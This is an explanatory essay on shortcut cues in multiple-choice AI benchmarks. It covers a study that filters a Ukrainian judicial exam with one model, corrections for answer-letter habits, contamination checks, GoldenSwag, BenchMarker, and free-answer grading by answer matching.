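Volodymyr Ovcharov's *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, which first appeared in August 2026, tested whether a filter built with one model protects a benchmark from stronger ones. It used 11,990 four-option questions for candidates to Ukraine's appellate courts, which the country's Higher Qualification Commission of Judges published with official answers. Simple rules do little better than chance on them. Always choosing the longest option scores 27.8%, and choosing the one with the most words scores 30.1%.

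Ovcharov used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, as the filter. Haiku answered every question eight times from a choices-only prompt, with the options in a random order each time. Ovcharov removed any question it got right at least five times, a threshold that pure guessing would reach on 2.7% of questions. Haiku was right 38.3% of the time overall, but its correct answers were concentrated in certain questions. It got 1,419 questions right all eight times, where guessing would produce fewer than one, and 3,517 wrong all eight times.

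The filter kept 8,128 questions, or 68%. With the question hidden, Haiku scored 20.4% on those, so the filter seemed to have removed the cues Haiku could use. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, still scored 51.5%.

Haiku's score is below chance because the filter keeps every question on which Haiku prefers a distractor. Other models often share that preference. Ten of the twelve other models in the August tests chose the same option as Haiku on 42% to 53% of the kept questions, compared with the 25% expected if their choices were unrelated. A filter like this therefore also lowers the scores of models that resemble the filtering model, even if they are good at picking up cues.

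### Correcting for answer habits

Many models favour a particular letter, which can look like skill if the right answer often has that letter. To correct for this, Ovcharov calculated the score that each model's habit would earn by itself. If the model gives letter $j$ in a share $q_j$ of its answers, and $j$ is correct in a share $g_j$ of the questions, that score is

$$h = \sum_{j} q_j\, g_j$$

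Llama 3.1 8B answers A 92% of the time, C 7% and D 1%. Among the kept questions, the right answer is A in 29.0%, C in 24.1% and D in 22.3%. Its habit is therefore worth

$$0.92 \times 0.290 + 0.07 \times 0.241 + 0.01 \times 0.223 \approx 0.286$$

or 28.7% with unrounded figures. Llama scored 29.2%, higher than most of the models tested, but only half a point of that can come from what the options say.

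The table gives accuracy in percent with the question hidden. The excess, in percentage points, is accuracy on the kept questions minus the score expected from habit. A dash means Ovcharov did not report a figure.

| Model | Removed questions | Kept questions | Expected from habit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.9 | 51.5 | 25.0 | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 49.3 | 25.3 | +24.0 |
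| GPT-5.4 | – | 34.9 | 24.4 | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0 | 32.0 | 23.8 | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 27.4 | 24.3 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 | 29.2 | 28.7 | +0.5 |
| Ministral 8B | 54.0 | 23.9 | 23.8 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.0 | 23.7 | 24.0 | −0.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 80.0 | 20.4 | 24.7 | −4.3 |

The other ten models were within 1.6 points of zero. Ovcharov added Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, among other models, in November 2026. Gemini's result shows that the filter's failure isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

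Ovcharov also checked 400 of the kept questions without the formula, by moving the right answer to each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignored the content, moving the answer wouldn't change how often it chose each letter, so its four accuracies would add up to 100%. Sonnet 4.6 has a strong position preference, scoring 12% when the right answer was at A and 65% when it was at D, but its accuracies add up to 143%. GPT-5.6 has almost no position preference, and its accuracies add up to 201%, an average of 50% per position.

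### Capability and size

Ovcharov concludes that leakage, meaning success without the question, increases with capability. Across eleven models, accuracy on the kept questions with the question hidden correlates with full accuracy on the same questions at $r = 0.916$. Using the same questions for both measures inflates this figure, so Ovcharov also correlated hidden-question accuracy with full accuracy on the removed questions, which gave $r = 0.813$. With so few models, the 95% interval for this second correlation is wide, from 0.415 to 0.950. Most of the correlation comes from GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6, since the other nine models all score within about three points of one another. Ovcharov presents the result as an observed association and only conjectures that it will continue in future models.

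Capability here means accuracy on the exam, not the number of parameters. Among the models whose size is public, the excess barely changes, from close to zero for models with 8, 12, 32 and 70 billion parameters to 1.6 points for one with about 120 billion and 3.1 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion. The Gopher series could show whether size makes a model better at answering without the question, but this study can't, because the companies behind the four models with large excesses don't disclose their sizes.

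The filter may also have hidden a more gradual rise. Averaging the scores on the removed and kept questions, weighted by the number of questions in each group, gives a rough answer-only score for the whole exam, before any correction for habit. This score is about 34% for Ministral 8B, 36% for Llama 3.3 70B, 45% for Sonnet 4.6 and 60% for GPT-5.6. Even the smaller models therefore do better than chance on the unfiltered exam. Much of the sharp divide between the leading models and the rest appears only after the filter removes the questions that nearly all the models can answer.

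### Whether the models remembered the exam

The questions and answers had been online since July 2024, so strong recent models may have trained on them. To look for signs of this, Ovcharov hid one distractor and asked models to reproduce it word for word. Examiners invent the distractors, so a model can't work out their wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close to the original wording on 8.6% of the questions tested, GPT-5.4 on 6.4% and the older GPT-4o on 1.0%, though GPT-4o refused most of the requests.

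The models therefore probably had some exposure to the exam, but without the question, they did no better on the items they could recite than on the others. Gemini did an estimated 3 points worse on them, with an interval from 20 points worse to 14 points better. Even a 14-point gain on 8.6% of the questions would add only about one point to Gemini's total, and its excess is 24 points. A model could still remember the right answer without being able to recite a distractor. Ovcharov also didn't run the test on GPT-5.6, the model with the largest excess.

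GPT-4o was also meant as a control, since its training data reportedly ends before the exam was published. Its excess was only 1.2 points. But GPT-4o is weaker than the models with large excesses, so its small excess may reflect less ability rather than less exposure to the exam.

### Real law among false options

One exam question concerns which acts a child under 14 may perform without an adult. The right answer is "minor everyday transactions". One distractor is "various everyday transactions", a phrase that does not appear in the law, and another garbles a right that the Civil Code does grant. Someone who knows the code can reject both without seeing the question. The remaining distractor, disposing of a bank deposit in one's own name, is legal in Ukraine from the age of 14, so a reader needs the question to reject it.

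As with ARC and HellaSwag, whether the first step is a shortcut depends on what the exam is for. Recognising genuine law is part of a judge's knowledge, and an exam of legal knowledge can reasonably reward it. But a judge also has to pick the rule that applies to the case, and a model that never saw the question hasn't shown it can do that.

Ovcharov's study doesn't establish how much of the models' success comes from knowledge, because it had no human baseline. If Ukrainian lawyers seeing only the answer options did much better than people without legal training, that would point to knowledge, while similar scores would point to style.

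Ovcharov searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of each answer option. In 19.6% of questions, exactly one option had a verbatim match, and that option was correct 65% of the time. Choosing the matching option and guessing at random on the other questions would score about 33%, not far below Haiku's 38.3% on the same exam, so statutory wording is a useful cue. Ovcharov instead counts the other questions as wrong, which gives an accuracy of 12.8%, below chance, and concludes that models aren't simply recognising quotations. A pilot sample gives better evidence that models don't depend on this cue. Haiku did somewhat better on questions whose right answer was a verbatim quotation and Sonnet did somewhat worse, and both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

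### Rewriting the options

If distractors are recognizable because they misstate the law, one fix is to replace them with true statements of law. Ovcharov replaced the distractors in 197 questions with correct answers to other questions in the same field, matched for type and length. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy with the question hidden fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, while its accuracy with the question shown fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%.

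One would expect this if Sonnet had been rejecting false law, but the new distractors also share the style of correct answers, so the experiment doesn't separate knowledge from style. The new score is below chance because the replacements resemble one another, which makes the right answer the odd one out. Ovcharov says the result is as exploitable as the original because a test-taker could reverse Sonnet's choices. But with four options, a test-taker who avoided Sonnet's choice and guessed among the other three would score only about 28%. A model that learned to look for the odd one out might do better.

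Having a model write the distractors is no safer. When Sonnet 4.6 wrote new distractors for 113 questions, it scored 38% answer-only with them, compared with 27% with the original human-written ones, although the difference could be due to chance with so few questions.

LEXam, the exam that passed Ovcharov's check, had never been filtered. It is a benchmark of Swiss university law exams, and the choices in its 1,655 four-option questions only refer to numbered statements in the question, as in "i and iii". GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% with the question hidden, and 80.8% and 64.2% respectively with it shown.

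Ovcharov concludes that the format of the options decides whether the problem can arise. The format does explain the score on LEXam, since options like "i and iii" have no legal content. But hiding the question also hides the numbered statements they refer to. A model that saw those statements without the rest of the question might still recognise which were real law, so moving them out of the options doesn't by itself make the question necessary. A fairer comparison would show the model only the statements and the options.

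### GoldenSwag

Filtering with several models should leave fewer cues than filtering with one, and Ovcharov recommends it. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) had already done something similar in *What the HellaSwag?* to produce GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of HellaSwag. Using annotations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they removed questions that had bad grammar, a context or correct answer that made no sense, or more than one good answer. They also removed questions whose options differed too much in length. Finally, they removed every question that at least seven of ten models had answered correctly without the context.

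Filtering left 1,525 of the 10,042 validation questions. On these, the smaller models scored below chance without the context, much as Haiku did on the exam it had filtered. With the context shown, the smaller models scored lower than on HellaSwag, and the larger ones scored higher.

Filtering left cues that a model could still learn through training. When Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the options alone, it reached 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on the original HellaSwag. The filter had removed questions that models found easy without such training, but people had still written the right endings and GPT the wrong ones. The cues may even have been easier to learn on GoldenSwag, because its right answers were more consistently well written.

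GoldenSwag's main drawback is its small size. Losing 85% of the questions makes the margin of error about two and a half times as large, or roughly two points either way for a model that scores 84%. *FIN-bench-v2* (Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless includes a hand-corrected machine translation of GoldenSwag in its Finnish test suite. The tasks were chosen by four criteria, such as whether scores rise steadily during training and whether they exceed chance. None of the four is an answer-only baseline, so a task full of learnable cues could meet them all.

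### Checking questions one at a time

*BenchMarker*, which Balepur and colleagues released in February 2026, flags faulty questions rather than trying to make a whole test unguessable. It checks whether a question appears online, whether it breaks any of 19 rules for writing exam questions, and whether models can answer it from the options without inferring the original question. For this last check, GPT-5's judgements matched a human annotator's on 82% of a validation sample. Always answering "no shortcut" would have matched on 64%.

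Removing the questions flagged for shortcuts barely changed the evaluation of ten commercial models. Their ranking stayed the same, and GPT-5's average accuracy fell from 87.8% to 87.7%. The models averaged 73% on the flagged questions and 77% on the others. On HellaSwag, the averages were 74% and 79%. If the models relied heavily on these shortcuts when they could see the question, the flagged questions should have been easier. But those questions may be harder for other reasons, such as vague wording. The ranking was also unlikely to change much, because the models' accuracy ranged widely, from 53% to 88%.

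The audit also shows that repairs can introduce new faults. From HellaSwag to GoldenSwag, the share of questions with more than one correct answer fell from 18% to 4%, but the share whose options don't fit the question grammatically rose from 68% to 79%. The share with shortcuts was 31% in HellaSwag and 34% in GoldenSwag, a difference that could be due to chance. MMLU-Pro, which added model-written distractors to MMLU, has more distractors that are also correct. In one question, the right answer is that an atomic number changes by "zero", and one of the distractors is that it "does not change". When Balepur and colleagues had three models rewrite faulty TruthfulQA questions, more than half of the rewritten questions contained a new error.

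BenchMarker needs several strong models to run, but most of the expense comes from checking the writing rules, which takes 19 separate judgements per question. It doesn't repair the questions it flags, so a researcher still has to discard or rewrite them.

### Asking for an answer without options

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options. In their method, answer matching, the model sees only the question, so it can't use cues in the options. It writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether this means the same as the reference answer.

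They base this on how well a model can tell the options apart. The table shows Qwen3-4B's percent accuracy after training on the options alone. MMMU-Pro's questions are about images, which the model didn't see either.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone |
|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 |
| TruthfulQA, revised version | 50 | 83 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51 |
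| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 |

Model-written options seem to contain stronger cues. On an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a language model, the trained model reached 61%, well above its score on MMLU itself.

Options can also help in ways that an answer-only baseline doesn't measure. On the MMLU-Pro entropy question, where the right answer is the only one without a unit, Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.89 J/K when it had no options. This is the entropy change for the gas alone, not the total. None of the ten options is 2.89, so a model given the list can detect the error and recalculate.

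Chandak and colleagues measured how well each method agreed with correct grading of free answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On hard mathematics problems, answer matching scored 0.97 even with a matching model of only 1.7 billion parameters, while ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26. Choosing the option with the highest likelihood after the question, the approach behind Gopher's full accuracy, scored 0.07. That method is at a particular disadvantage on these problems because the model has no chance to work through them. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, matching models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

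Switching from multiple choice to free answers also changes the model rankings. Small commercial chat models such as GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, while Gemma 3 27B fell on MMLU-Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20 points across the models, all from 2025 or earlier, and the best scored about 60%. Multiple choice can also make small models look closer to a benchmark's ceiling than they are. Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters seemed to have nearly mastered MMLU-Pro and the mathematics problems when tested that way, but even the 32-billion-parameter versions reached only about 60% on free answers.

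In a comparison of 17 models, grading free answers this way cost no more than multiple choice, because models write longer replies when they have options to consider. The bigger problem is that many questions don't work without their options. Some, such as "Which of the following is correct?", make no sense, and others have several right answers. An automatic filter removed more than half of MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues then checked 800 of the remaining questions by hand and kept 493. Law, history and psychology lost the most questions. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could get credit for vague answers or for giving several at once.

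The need for a single right answer is a serious obstacle for tests of common sense. A bearded man who talks to a camera could do many sensible things next, and there are many ways to make an outdoor pillow. HellaSwag, PIQA and most of Social IQa would therefore need long lists of acceptable answers or a grader that can judge plausibility without a reference answer. WinoGrande would be easy to convert, since the answer is one of two names in the sentence, but its answer-only score is already at chance.
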